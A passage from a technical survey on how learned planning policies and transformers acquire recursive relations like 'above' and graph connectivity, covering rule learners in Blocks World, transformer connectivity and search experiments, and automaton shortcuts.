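| Grid (100) | 27 | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| Logistics (100) | 25 | 70 | 0 | 97 |
| Satellite (100) | 73 | 54 | 26 | 100 |

In Grid, lookahead alone was enough, because the search handles the routes that the network could not represent. In Logistics, lookahead with the older encoding solved nothing, and only the combination came close to solving everything. Aichmüller and colleagues added no derived relations. They argue that the search passes through the intermediate states itself, so the network does not need some of the features that would require a third variable.

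The Blocks World result is the largest in this line of work. After training on at most 20 blocks, the policy with lookahead solved all 90 problems, including one with 488 blocks, again without "above". The policies without lookahead failed on 14 problems, all in the hardest group. Some of these failures may reflect limits on choices and time rather than anything the network was unable to compute. Every policy was limited to 1,000 choices per problem. Emptying all the towers and rebuilding them can take four actions per block, because the hand lifts and puts down each block twice. With 488 blocks, that is up to about 1,950 actions, which is over the limit. With lookahead, a jump that lifts a block and puts it down counts as one choice, which reduces the total to about 976. The policies with lookahead also had an hour per problem instead of 15 minutes.

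## Rule learners that build the recursive relation from a grammar

Researchers cannot tell from a graph network's weights whether its policy uses "above", so they have to infer this from tests. Other learners write their policies as readable rules, so anyone can check whether "above" appears in a policy and whether a person or the learner put it there.

### Background predicates written by hand

*Learning to Take Actions* (Khardon, 1999) studies learners that observe a teacher's solutions and produce an ordered list of rules. In each state, the policy follows the first rule whose conditions are true. Khardon's example policy for Blocks World uses two recursive predicates, "above" and "in place". A block is in place if it sits on its goal support and that support is also in place.

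In his experiments, a person supplied these predicates. Khardon's theory covers a learner that invents them, but he left this part out of L2ACT, the program he built. Martín and Geffner (2004), in *Learning Generalized Policies from Planning Examples Using Concept Languages*, report that he added four background predicates for the Blocks World tests in *Learning Action Strategies for Planning Domains* (Khardon, 1997), among them "above" and "in place". After training on 4,800 problems with 8 blocks, the policy solved 79% of problems with 8 blocks, 60% with 15 and 48% with 20. (Khardon's 1999 summary puts the last figure at about 60%.)

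A policy can have "above" in its input and still generalise poorly. Khardon's rules could have only two conditions and three variables. The training examples also came from a planner whose choices no list of rules could reproduce exactly, which made them harder to fit.

### A grammar for classes of blocks

Martín and Geffner wanted to do without background predicates. Their learner combines the basic predicates using a concept language, a small grammar for describing classes of objects. The grammar can intersect two classes, take the complement of a class, reverse a relation, chain two relations together, or take the transitive closure of a relation. Applied to "on", the last operation produces "above". A longer combination is:

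∀on-goal⁺.(on-goal = on)

Here on-goal links each block to the one it should sit on, and the plus sign marks the transitive closure. The bracketed part describes blocks already in the right position. The whole expression therefore applies to a block if every block that belongs beneath it is in the right position.

Martín and Geffner trained on only 50 random problems with 5 blocks. They recorded every optimal action in each state along the solutions, which gave 1,086 examples. The learner paired 240,381 class descriptions with three actions and repeatedly selected the rule that best fitted the remaining examples. The resulting policy solved 99.1% of new problems with 5 blocks and 99.0% of those with 25. Its rules contained closures that nobody had supplied by name. One such rule is to pick up a clear block if its goal support is clear and well placed.

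Eliminating the last 1% of failures was harder. Martín and Geffner added 17 examples from the problems that the policy had failed, and the next policy solved only 38% of the problems with 25 blocks. The one after that solved 32%. After seven rounds and 1,288 examples, they had a policy that solved every test problem, including some with 200 blocks. The closure operator was available in every round, so the policies differed in how they combined it with other conditions. Small training problems allowed combinations that usually worked with 5 blocks but often failed with 25.

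The grammar only partly explains the improvement over Khardon's results. Martín and Geffner also simplified the actions so that each involves a single block, and they recorded all the optimal actions in a state instead of one. They describe their choice of candidate descriptions as largely arbitrary. A simpler set gave poor policies, and a larger one was too big to search.

### Two rules for clearing a block

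Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, write policies as rules about how certain features of the state should change. Two features are enough for clearing a block x: H is true when the hand holds a block, and n is the number of blocks above x. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, give the policy in this form:

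¬H, n > 0 ↦ H, n↓

H ↦ ¬H

The left side of each rule lists conditions, and the right side lists the changes the next action must make. Any feature missing from the right side must keep its value. The first rule applies when the hand is empty and something is above x, and it requires an action that fills the hand and lowers n. The second applies when the hand is full, and it requires an action that empties the hand and leaves n unchanged, so the policy cannot put the block back above x.

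In one example, the goal is clear(A), and A is on the table with B, C and D stacked on it in that order. The number of blocks above A, n, starts at 3. Lifting D lowers n to 2, and putting D on the table doesn't change it. Lifting C lowers n to 1. Once C is on the table, lifting B lowers n to 0, so A is clear after five actions. When A is at the bottom of a tower of fifty blocks, the same two rules take 97 actions, which is the minimum.

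### How training selects the features

The grammar builds n from "on" in a few steps. It takes the closure of "on", selects the objects that this closure links to x, and counts them:

n = |∃on⁺.{x}|

Francès and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the number of symbols in its expression. The feature that covers towers of any height has four (∃, on, + and x). Describing only the block directly on x takes three symbols, ∃on.{x}. Describing the block two links up takes five, ∃on.(∃on.{x}), and each further link adds two. A learner that favours simple features may therefore choose the general feature over one that reaches exactly two links, even if all its training towers are short.

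The learner generates every feature up to a complexity limit, usually 8, and passes them to a Max-SAT solver, a program that satisfies a set of logical constraints while minimising a total penalty. The solver selects which features to keep and labels transitions between states as good or bad. Every state short of the goal must have a good transition, and no sequence of good transitions may be more than twice as long as the shortest plan from the same state. Two transitions that change the selected features in the same way must have the same label. Training requires no solved examples because the training problems are small enough to list all their states.

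For clearing A, training on one five-block problem was enough and took six seconds. The solver needed something like n to satisfy the constraints. Suppose B is on A, D is on C, and E is on the table. Lifting B clears A in one action. Lifting D first would make the plan three actions long, over the limit of two, so this transition must be bad.

Suppose C is on B, B is on A, and E is on D. The hand can lift only C or E. If H and clear(A) are the only features, both lifts look the same as the bad transition, because the hand becomes full and A stays covered. The state would then have no good transition. The solver needs a feature like n, which changes when the hand lifts C but not when it lifts E.

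The learned policy had a third feature, clear(x), and a third rule. The solver needed clear(x) because its features also had to distinguish goal states from all others, and n is 0 both when x is clear and when the hand is holding x.

### Nine domains, five with chains

Francès and colleagues learned policies for nine domains. Some policies use a closure, and others use a distance, which is the smallest number of links between two objects. The grammar can build both, and computing either one requires following chains of any length.

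| Domain | Training problems | Largest training size | Features in pool | Time | Chain feature in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a block | 1 | 5 blocks | 532 | 6 s | Closure of "on" |
| Putting x on y | 1 | 5 blocks | 1,412 | 33 s | None |
| All of Blocks World | 2 | 5 blocks | 1,896 | 80 s | Closure of "on" |
| Gripper | 1 | 4 balls | 835 | 2 s | None |
| Collecting rewards | 1 | 5 × 5 grid | 514 | 2 s | Distance |
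| Delivery | 2 | 4 × 4 grid | 1,373 | 51 min | Distance |
| Visitall | 1 | 3 × 3 grid | 188 | 3 s | Distance |
| Spanner | 3 | 6 locations, 10 spanners | 764 | 32 s | None |
| Miconic | 2 | 4 passengers, 7 floors | 1,073 | 41 s | None |

Putting x on y is an exception, because the solver left out the closure of "on" even though it was in the pool. The learned policy takes blocks off any tower until x and y are both clear. It recognises these moves by the number of clear blocks. Lifting a block from a tower uncovers the one beneath it, so the number stays the same, while lifting a lone block from the table lowers it.

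This policy wastes actions, but with five blocks the waste stays within the limit. Suppose z is on x, y is clear, and w is on v. The shortest plan has four actions, but the policy may unstack w first and take six. With a tower of four blocks in place of w and v, the policy could take ten actions when four are enough. A training problem with seven blocks would therefore have ruled this policy out, so the choice between the wasteful shortcut and a more exact policy depended on the size of the training problem.

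For all of Blocks World, the policy has a single rule with four alternative sets of changes. One of its features is the number of objects for which everything beneath is already in its goal position, which requires the closure of "on". The rule implements the familiar strategy of moving misplaced blocks to the table and building the goal towers from the bottom up. The policy solved 100 test problems with 10 to 30 blocks.

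Spanner shows how much the form of the policy can matter. Ståhlberg and colleagues had to add the closure of "link" to their network's input to solve it reliably, because the network's value has to fall with every step along the corridor, and that requires the distance to the end. The rule policy has no such feature. If the agent's location is empty, the agent moves on, and otherwise it picks up a spanner or tightens a nut. It therefore never leaves a spanner behind, and it doesn't use the distance. The rule relies on the fact that an agent in an empty location can only move forward. Francès and colleagues note that it would stop working if the domain had an action that did nothing.

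### Why the policy works at every size

Dong and colleagues could only estimate their network's success rate from tests. With readable rules, a person can prove that a policy always succeeds. Francès and colleagues prove this by hand, in two steps, for almost every domain in the table.

The first step shows that the policy never gets stuck when clearing x. A full hand can always put its block on the table, and an empty hand can always lift the top block of x's tower if x is not yet clear.

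The second step shows that the policy cannot run forever. We can write the state as the pair (n, H), where H is 1 if the hand is full and 0 if it is empty, and compare pairs by n first and by H only if n is equal. On the four-block tower, the pairs are (3, 0), (2, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each pair is smaller than the one before, because lifting lowers n and putting down lowers H. Neither number can fall below zero, so the sequence has to end for a tower of any height, and by the first step it can end only at the goal.

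Bonet and Geffner built the second step into the learning. No rule in the clearing policy raises n, so n can change only a limited number of times. While n stays the same, the only rule that can apply is the one that empties the hand, and it cannot apply twice in a row. The policy must therefore stop, whatever H and n stand for, and a computer can check this from the rules alone.

If the second rule allowed n to change when the hand puts a block down, the policy would no longer be guaranteed to stop, because it could lift the same block and put it back above x again and again. A correct policy must also always have a next action and never enter a state from which the goal is out of reach. The learner checks both conditions on its training problems, but a person still has to prove them for larger problems.

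Spanner differs from the other domains in the proofs because missing a spanner can make the problem unsolvable. Francès and colleagues argue only informally that the policy avoids this.

### Larger pools and a faster learner

The Max-SAT solver has to process every transition of every training problem, together with every feature, so it can handle only small problems and pools of up to about 2,000 features. Bonet and Geffner replaced it with a greedy method. A planner first solves some training problems, and the actions in its plans count as good. For each task that the features must perform, such as telling a good transition from a bad one, the learner lists the features that could do it. It then adds simple features that appear on many of these lists until it has at least one from every list. When the resulting policy gets stuck on a training problem, the planner supplies another good action,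 and the learner starts again.

The method no longer guarantees that the learner will find a policy if the pool allows one. In return, it handled pools of up to about 262,000 features and problems with millions of states. For clearing a block, it took ten seconds to find a policy with two features and two rules among 13,579 candidates, using one plan of seven actions.

Bonet and Geffner tried 34 domains and learned policies for 20, most of them in less than ten minutes. For 14 of the 20, a single plan plus some corrections was enough. Learning a policy for all of Blocks World, in the version where lifting a block and putting it down are separate actions, took more than three and a half hours with training problems of 10 blocks. The policy had 24 rules and solved all 30 test problems, which had 20 to 45 blocks. In some states, however, no available action satisfied any rule, and a short search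 was needed to find a suitable state further ahead. The policy was therefore not correct at every size, though it rarely failed.

Learning a policy for Sokoban with one stone on a 7 × 7 grid took nearly eight hours. The policy had 50 rules for 8 training problems, and Bonet and Geffner themselves call it highly overfitted. In Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches, the learned policy solved every training problem but only 42% of the larger ones.

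Three of the 14 failures were timeouts after 12 hours. In the other 11, including Logistics and Rovers, some useful action changed none of the features in the pool. Bonet and Geffner believe that raising the complexity limit would not help in most of these cases, because the grammar can express only what can be said with two variables. Graph networks have the same limit. The closure operator lets the grammar follow a chain of any length, but it does not add a third variable.

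### What complex features cost

The number of possible features grows exponentially with the complexity limit. For the task of putting x on y, Francès and colleagues had 1,412 features at a limit of 8, and Bonet and Geffner had 183,322 at a limit of 15. The two pools are not strictly comparable, but between them the number of features about doubles with each additional symbol.

This growth particularly affects learners that try to build a value function, a formula for a state's value. Clearing a block needs only a short formula, such as 2n + H when the hand must also be empty at the end. But Ståhlberg and colleagues report that a 2019 method by Francès, Corrêa and others could not learn general value functions for Logistics and Blocks World, which appeared to need features of complexity 22 and 49. If the pool kept doubling, a complexity limit of 49 would produce around 3 × 10¹⁵ features.

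The rule policy for Blocks World needs no feature with complexity above 6. A value function has to combine all the remaining work into one number that falls at every step, whereas a rule only has to specify which changes are acceptable in the current state. Graph networks don't need an explicit pool of features, because training shapes their features directly, but nobody can read those features or use them in a proof.

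### How much the closure operator gives away

In the clearing task, "on" is the only relation between two objects in the input. Francès and colleagues' grammar takes closures only of the basic relations and their reverses, so there were just two closures, "above" and "below". Training selected one of them, linked it to x, added a count of the blocks, and rejected more than 500 other features. Francès and colleagues supplied the idea that following a relation to the end of the chain might be useful when they wrote the grammar.

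Supplying the operator is a much weaker hint than supplying "above". The same operator works for every relation in every domain, so nobody has to know in advance which relation a policy will need. The policies for putting x on y and for Spanner also show that a learner does not use the operator just because it is there.

The program that evaluates the features does the computation that grows with the tower, and the two rules receive only the final count.

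### Learning the recursive clauses

A learner without a closure operator would have to write a recursive definition of a relation like "above" itself. *Theory reconstruction* (2016) describes the general task, predicate invention, as extending a learner's vocabulary with new concepts and relations defined in terms of the observable ones. An invented predicate can shorten the learned rules, and reusing it can let the learner take larger steps later in its search. Inventing "above" is a harder test because it needs recursion, which most invented predicates do not.

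Khardon proved in 1999 that this is possible for a learner that sees only a teacher's actions. His method tries every recursive definition with exactly two rules, one that uses only the basic predicates and one that mentions the new predicate once among its conditions. The two-line definition of "above" has this form.

Before learning any policy, the program applies each candidate definition to each example repeatedly until it yields no new facts. It then learns an ordinary list of rules that can use any of the candidates. If a policy of this kind fits the teacher's actions, the program will find one.

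The learner still receives a template for recursion, but the template is less restrictive than a closure operator. For example, it allows "in place", whose second rule compares the current state with the goal at every link. It excludes the doubling method, which would use "above" twice in one rule.

For a fixed number of conditions per rule, the number of candidate recursive predicates grows only polynomially with the number of basic predicates. But even with two basic predicates and two conditions per rule, Khardon's formula allows about 13 trillion. This is a loose upper bound that counts many definitions more than once, but it suggests why L2ACT did not include the method. Khardon regards the result as an addition to his theory of learning policies and says that predicate invention by enumeration is not interesting in its own right.

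Other early methods were more selective about which predicates to try. According to Khardon, Shavlik's method (1990) looks for repeated structure in the explanation of a solved problem, and Zelle and Mooney's (1994) invents a predicate when the rule it is building gives wrong answers.

*Pac-Learning Recursive Logic Programs* (Cohen, 1995) showed that a learner can find the definitions of some kinds of recursive program in polynomial time. One such kind has two clauses, one recursive and one not. "Above" has this form, and it also meets the requirement that each new variable in a clause has at most one possible value, since a block sits on at most one other block. But Cohen's learner has more help than Khardon's. It can propose a definition and receive a counterexample if the definition is wrong, and it has another source of information about the base case. Someone must therefore already know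 which pairs of blocks belong in "above", whereas a learner that sees only actions has to work out that such a relation would be useful.

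## Graph connectivity, where a transformer learns the algorithm or counts neighbours

Supervised training on graph connectivity gives a network the help that Cohen's learner needs, because each training example contains a graph and correct labels showing whether a path links each pair of nodes. Connectivity is the transitive closure of "edge", so the task is the general form of learning "above" from "on". A network trained on these correct labels can still learn the wrong rule. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows when this happens and how to choose training graphs that prevent it.

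### Near perfect on random graphs, wrong on two chains

The networks receive a graph of n nodes as an n-by-n table. The entry for nodes i and j is 1 if an edge links them or if they are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The output is another n-by-n table, which should be positive exactly where a path exists between the two nodes. Ye and colleagues count a graph as solved only if every entry is right.

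Two-layer transformers were trained on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. Training used a billion graphs, each only once, out of about 10⁵⁷ possible ones. The networks solved almost every new graph from the same generator.

Ye and colleagues then tested the networks on two other kinds of 20-node graph. One had two separate chains of ten nodes each, and the other had two separate cliques of ten nodes each, meaning groups in which every node has an edge to every other. The networks solved almost none of either kind. Trying many training settings and adding layers did not help.

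Lack of depth cannot explain the two-layer networks' failure on the chains, because the ends of a ten-node chain are nine links apart and two layers can cover up to nine.

### How two layers cover nine links

To prove this, Ye and colleagues used a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its output to the earlier results instead of adding it to them. If h is a table with one row of features per node, a layer computes

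h ← [h, (1/n) ReLU(h W hᵀ) h]

Here W holds the layer's trained weights, and h has one row per node, which initially lists the node itself and its neighbours. The product h W hᵀ gives every pair of nodes a score, and ReLU replaces negative scores with 0. Each node then receives the sum of all nodes' rows, weighted by its scores with them.

The simplest choice for W is the identity matrix, which makes the score of two nodes positive when their lists overlap. In a chain numbered 1 to 10, node 1 starts with the list 1–2 and node 3 with 2–4. Both lists contain node 2, so node 1 adds node 3's list to its own and reaches node 4, three links away. In the second layer, node 1 has the list 1–4 and node 7 has 4–10. These overlap at node 4, so node 1 reaches node 10.

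If each node's list covers nodes up to m links away, two nodes with overlapping lists can be up to 2m links apart. Adding the other node's list extends this by another m links, so each layer triples the reach, whereas the method for "above" in the earlier sections doubled it. If A is the input table, an entry of Aᵏ counts the k-step walks between two nodes. A walk may pause at a node, so the entry is positive exactly when the nodes are at most k links apart. Each layer turns Aᵐ into Aᵐ × Aᵐ × Aᵐ = A³ᵐ.

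A transformer with L layers can therefore reach nodes up to 3^L links away, which is 3, 9 or 27 links for one, two or three layers. The diameter of a graph is the longest distance between any two connected nodes, so tripling is a valid shortcut for all graphs with a diameter of at most 3^L.

Ye and colleagues also prove that no choice of non-negative weights makes the network correct on every graph beyond this distance. Suppose that, on some graph, a two-layer network gives a positive score to two nodes with no path between them. At most 12 nodes cause this mistake. If we copy them into a new graph and add a separate chain of 11 nodes, whose ends are ten links apart, the mistake remains because non-negative weights cannot cancel it. If the network never makes such a mistake on any graph, information passes only between overlapping lists. The reach then at most triples in each layer, so the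 network misses the path between the ends of the chain.

Trained networks had the same limits, even though training did not force their weights to be non-negative. The simplified two-layer transformer was at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 links apart and unreliable beyond that. With three layers, the limit was 27 links. An ordinary two-layer transformer was also unreliable beyond 9 links.

### Following edges or counting them

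Renaming the nodes of a graph does not change which of them are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer of the simplified transformer respects this symmetry, W consists of square blocks, each of the form aI + bJ, where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix filled with ones, and a and b are numbers. The trained weights came close to this form, although training did not impose it.

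The I part compares two nodes' lists entry by entry, so it responds only to overlap. Over several layers, it multiplies adjacency matrices as described above. The J part multiplies the lists' totals, regardless of which nodes are on them. In the first layer, a node's total is its degree, or number of neighbours, plus one for itself. The J part therefore gives a high score to any two nodes that both have many neighbours, whether or not a path links them.

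In a graph of two ten-node cliques, every node has a total of 10, so the J part scores 10 × 10 = 100 for every pair, including pairs from different cliques. The I part scores 10 for two nodes in the same clique, because their lists share all ten nodes, and 0 for two nodes in different cliques. In a graph of two chains, the J part scores 9 for any two inner nodes, even if they are in different chains.

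The degree rule is often right on random graphs. With 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, about a fifth of the nodes have no neighbours, so they have no path to any other node. Nodes with several neighbours mostly belong to the same large connected part. This makes the rule a spurious shortcut, and the trained networks mixed it with the real algorithm.

### Why pairs out of reach reward the degree rule

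Suppose a two-layer network trains on a graph containing a connected pair of nodes ten links apart. The I part gives this pair a score of 0 whatever its weights are, so training strengthens the J part, which is the only part that can raise the score. But a stronger J part also raises the scores of unconnected pairs, and training penalises this.

The balance between these two effects follows from the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss in Ye and colleagues' analysis turns each score into a probability φ that the pair is connected. A connected pair pushes the J part up with strength (1 − φ)/φ, and a separate pair pushes it down with strength 1. Both strengths are multiplied by how much the J part affects that pair's score. If the network already gives a connected pair φ = 0.99, the upward push is only about 0.01. If it gives the pair φ = 0.01, the push is 99,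 as much as 99 separate pairs push down.

When every connected pair is within reach, the I part can bring φ close to 1 for all of them. The upward pushes from these pairs then fade, but the downward pushes from disconnected pairs remain, so the J part shrinks. When some connected pairs are out of reach, their upward pushes persist unless the J part supplies the missing score.

Early in training, the network is not yet confident about any connected pair, so both parts grow. In a one-layer network trained on graphs of eight nodes, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the J part's share of the weights fell.

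The proof that training removes the J part holds only if the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones at the point where training settles. Limiting the distances in the training graphs makes this more likely but does not guarantee it, so the case for limiting them also depends on experiments.

### Training graphs that reach the limit but do not pass it

Ye and colleagues retrained the ordinary two-layer transformer with only one change, leaving out every random graph with a diameter above 9. The network could then solve the graphs with two chains, and it did better on those with two cliques. In the one-layer network, the same kind of selection raised the I part's share of the weights to nearly 100%.

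Removing too many graphs also hurts performance. A one-layer network can reach nodes up to 3 links away. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer networks on eight-node graphs with a maximum diameter of 2, 3 or 4, then tested them on pairs of chains of length 2 and 3. The network trained with a maximum of 2 handled the shorter chains but failed on the longer ones, and the one trained with a maximum of 4 struggled with both. Only a maximum of 3 gave good results on both lengths, so the training graphs should go up to the network's limit but not beyond it.

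*Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026) reports a similar effect for networks that predict the distance from a source node. Two fixed-depth networks trained on distances up to 5 were accurate in that range but were off by about three links on average at distance 8. When training included distances up to 8, the same networks were accurate throughout. They had enough layers, so the failure came from the distances missing in training.

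When Ye and colleagues mixed in a small proportion of graphs beyond the limit, the network still solved all the two-chain graphs, as long as the I part made up more than about 90% of the weights (measured by their squares).

The failure of the deeper networks is harder to explain. Three layers can reach 27 links, and two nodes in a 20-node graph can be at most 19 links apart, so every connected pair was within reach. Ye and colleagues point to the lack of training graphs at the network's limit. But a one-layer network trained without such graphs still handled chains as long as the distances it had trained on. Perhaps long distances were too rare in the random graphs for the deeper networks to learn from them.

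Another way to prevent the degree rule is to make degrees useless. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) tests networks on problems that each contain a random tree of 20 nodes and a separate copy of it. The network must decide which of two nodes is reachable from a given root. One is in the root's tree and the other is the matching node in the copy, so both have the same depth and the same number of neighbours. A network that only counts neighbours gets half the answers right, the same as guessing.

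### The tests change structure but not size

Ye and colleagues ran all their structural tests on graphs with the same number of nodes as the training graphs. Each node's input is a row of n numbers for an n-node graph, so a network built for 20 nodes cannot accept a graph of 21. Their result therefore concerns out-of-distribution structure and is not direct evidence about size generalisation. The relational networks that Luo and colleagues trained on connectivity did not have this size restriction.

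The form aI + bJ suggests a way around this restriction. With 20 nodes, the simplified transformer's first layer has 1,600 weights, but under the symmetry just eight numbers determine them all. The same eight numbers define a first layer for any number of nodes. Ye and colleagues did not test reusing them on graphs of other sizes, and doing so would not extend the model's reach beyond 3^L links. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) addresses the limit on reach by training one shared attention block on connectivity and repeating it more often on harder graphs, but each node's input still has as many numbers as the graph has nodes.

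The theory also covers only undirected random graphs. For a set of towers, undirected connectivity shows which blocks are in the same tower but not which is higher. This relation is weaker than "above", but it is enough for clearing a block A that has something on it, because the block to lift is the clear one connected to A.

Changing the graph structure does not expose every shortcut. *MINAR* (2026) examines a graph network trained both to compute shortest distances from a source and to decide which nodes the source can reach. To decide whether a node was reachable, the network checked whether its estimated distance was below a threshold. It still got every answer right on a large out-of-distribution test set. This rule should fail only if a real distance exceeds the threshold or the estimate is wrong, so *MINAR* found it by inspecting the network's internals.

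### Learning one graph from examples

A network can also learn connectivity in a single graph without ever seeing the whole graph. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers to answer whether a directed path leads from one node to another, given only the two nodes' names. The transformers had to infer the graph from the training pairs and then answer for new pairs.

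This worked well when the graph was a two-dimensional grid with all edges pointing right or up. Each node has two coordinates, and a path from one node to another exists exactly when neither coordinate of the second is smaller than that of the first. If the model learns these coordinates during training, it doesn't need to search. The Neural Logic Machines in Blocks World had a similar advantage, but their input included the coordinates.

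The transformers struggled when the graph consisted of many separate chains. With 100 nodes in ten chains, the network must encode which chain each node belongs to as well as its position along that chain. Larger networks learned the grids better but did not improve as much on the chains. Longer chains made the task easier if the number of chains stayed the same. What the networks learned applies only to one particular graph, so it would not help with a new arrangement of towers.

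### Learning to search as graphs grow

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to choosing an action. The network receives a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path to the goal. The paper measures difficulty by the lookahead, the number of links the network must follow to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If the goal is five links away and the only other branch ends after three, the lookahead is 3, because following three links rules out the wrong branch.

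In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million such problems, with up to 41 nodes, had low accuracy even at a lookahead of 5. Saparov and colleagues then generated problems in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common. They made the wrong branches at least as long as the right one and added extra nodes and edges so that a model could not infer the answer from node degrees. A network trained on these problems was nearly perfect on all the test sets, including the ordinary random graphs.

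This does not contradict Ye and colleagues, who improved training by removing long distances, because the two groups started with opposite problems. Here, six layers were enough for a lookahead of 20, since five doublings cover 32 links, but the ordinary random graphs contained too few long searches.

Saparov and colleagues also traced how the trained networks found their answers. They changed individual attention weights to see which mattered, then identified what information those weights carried. For every node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges the sets of nodes whose paths meet, so the sets can double in size with each layer. The network's use of this method accounted for almost all the problems they examined, and the same analysis did not find the method in an untrained network.

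However, the network did not always merge the largest sets available. It never needed to, because its six layers were enough for the training lookaheads, which were at most 20. This explains why another network, trained on lookaheads up to 12, also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but none longer. It had learned a correct method and had more layers than it needed, but the lookaheads it could handle depended on the training problems.

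Larger graphs also made the method harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks 14 times for each maximum graph size, and the proportion of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the size grew. Increasing the number of weights did not help on graphs of up to 31 nodes. Letting the network write out the steps of a search made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. All these networks were small, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would do better.

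*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gives a more favourable theoretical result for networks that write out their search. It proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitably chosen examples and apply it to graphs it has not seen. With one layer, the combined size of the vectors, attention heads and numerical precision would have to grow with the square of the number of nodes, while with two layers it grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. The vectors still have to be longer for larger graphs, so this result too is about new graphs rather than larger ones.

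### Counting edges when a path is too long

The transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained on 16-node trees contains both a search and a counting rule. When a path has more than five links, the transformer joins pieces that it traced separately or checks for leaves.

The network builds the pieces without information about the goal, because the list of edges comes first in the input and each token can use only information from earlier tokens. At some positions whose own information is no longer needed, the network selects a node and traces the path upwards from it. If this piece overlaps with the path traced from the goal, the network can join them and climb several links at once. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored pieces with ones from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four links and almost none at five, but it changed the predictions considerably on longer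 paths.

The network checks for leaves by counting edges. In the last two layers, each edge raises the score of the node it starts from and lowers the score of the node it points to, except that the network ignores edges starting from the current node. Suppose the current node has two children, C and D, and only C has a child of its own. The edge from C to its child raises C's score, while nothing changes D's score, so the network moves to C. Elsewhere in the tree, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out for most nodes, and leaves only lose points.

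This rule needs the same number of layers however far away the goal is, because it does not use the goal. It works in these trees because a long path takes up most of the 16 nodes, so the wrong branches are often single leaves. On Ye and colleagues' account, training would favour such a rule when paths are too long for the network to trace. In a larger tree, both children would more often have children of their own, and counting edges would no longer show which one leads to the goal.

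## State tracking and plan checking, where counting can replace replaying each step

In some tasks, counting always gives the right answer, whereas counting neighbours or edges is an unreliable guide to paths in a graph. Suppose a light starts off and is controlled by a string of 1s and 0s, where 1 means "press the switch" and 0 means "do nothing". You can find the light's final state by replaying the string symbol by symbol or by counting the 1s, because the light is on exactly when their number is odd.

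The light is a small finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states in which each symbol it reads determines the next state. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that a transformer can report the state after every one of T symbols with far fewer than T layers, even though following an automaton seems to require one sequential step per symbol. They define a shortcut as a network that gives the right answer on every string of length T and whose depth grows more slowly than T, so their shortcuts are valid by definition. They look for shortcuts whose width grows only polynomially, because a wide enough network could memorise every string.

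### Combining moves instead of following states

A robot is in a corridor of four cells, numbered from left to right, with a wall at each end. It is given the moves "right, right, left, right", and a move into a wall has no effect. A network that tracks the robot one move at a time needs the robot's current cell before it can apply the next move. The general construction avoids this by computing where each pair of moves leads from every possible cell, then combining the pairs.

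| Starting cell | After "right, right" | After "left, right" | After all four moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column follows from the two before it. From cell 1, the first pair leads to cell 3, and from there the second pair leads back to cell 3. Each further round doubles the number of moves covered, so 100 moves take seven rounds. This is the doubling method for "above", applied to a sequence of moves instead of a tower. The method works for every finite automaton, using vectors whose length is proportional to the number of states.

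A transformer can even simulate many automata at a depth that does not depend on T. A theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965 shows that automata can be broken into simple parts. Constant depth is possible if every part is either a counter that wraps round after a fixed number, like the light, or a memory cell that keeps its value until a symbol overwrites it. One transformer layer can handle a part of either kind. Automata made only of these parts are called "solvable". An automaton that tracks rearrangements of four items is solvable, but one that tracks five items, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's depth experiment, is not. If a constant-depth transformer of moderate width could do that task, the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

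Tracking the robot takes only two layers, however long the corridor is. The first adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the robot stood at a wall. No wall has blocked a move since then, so the sum of the later moves gives the robot's distance from that wall.

### Accuracy at the training length

To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. Every string had 100 symbols, and the training data included the correct state after each symbol. For every automaton, there was a depth at which the best of 20 runs predicted the correct state at more than 99% of positions.

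| Automaton | States | Best run, 2 layers | Best run, 8 layers | Best run, 16 layers | Median run, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of nine cells | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Light switch | 2 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Rearranging four items | 24 | 17.6% | 72.5% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Rearranging five items | 120 | 11.8% | 51.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Training was erratic, and with two layers the median run on the light switch reached only 83%. The networks needed about as many layers for four items as for five, although only the four-item task has a constant-depth solution in theory. Strings of 100 symbols are too short to distinguish constant from logarithmic depth. In the corridor networks, some attention heads averaged evenly over all earlier moves and others focused on the latest visit to a wall, as in the two-layer construction.

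### Counts that training almost never produced

The light switch shows how such a shortcut can fail. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, the running counts of 1s are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Dividing by 2 leaves remainders of 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the light ends up off. An attention layer can compute all the counts in parallel, and the feed-forward network after it can turn each count into a remainder. An ordinary feed-forward network has no remainder operation, so in the construction it stores what amounts to a table with one entry per possible count. Training can fill in only the entries for counts that occur in the training data.

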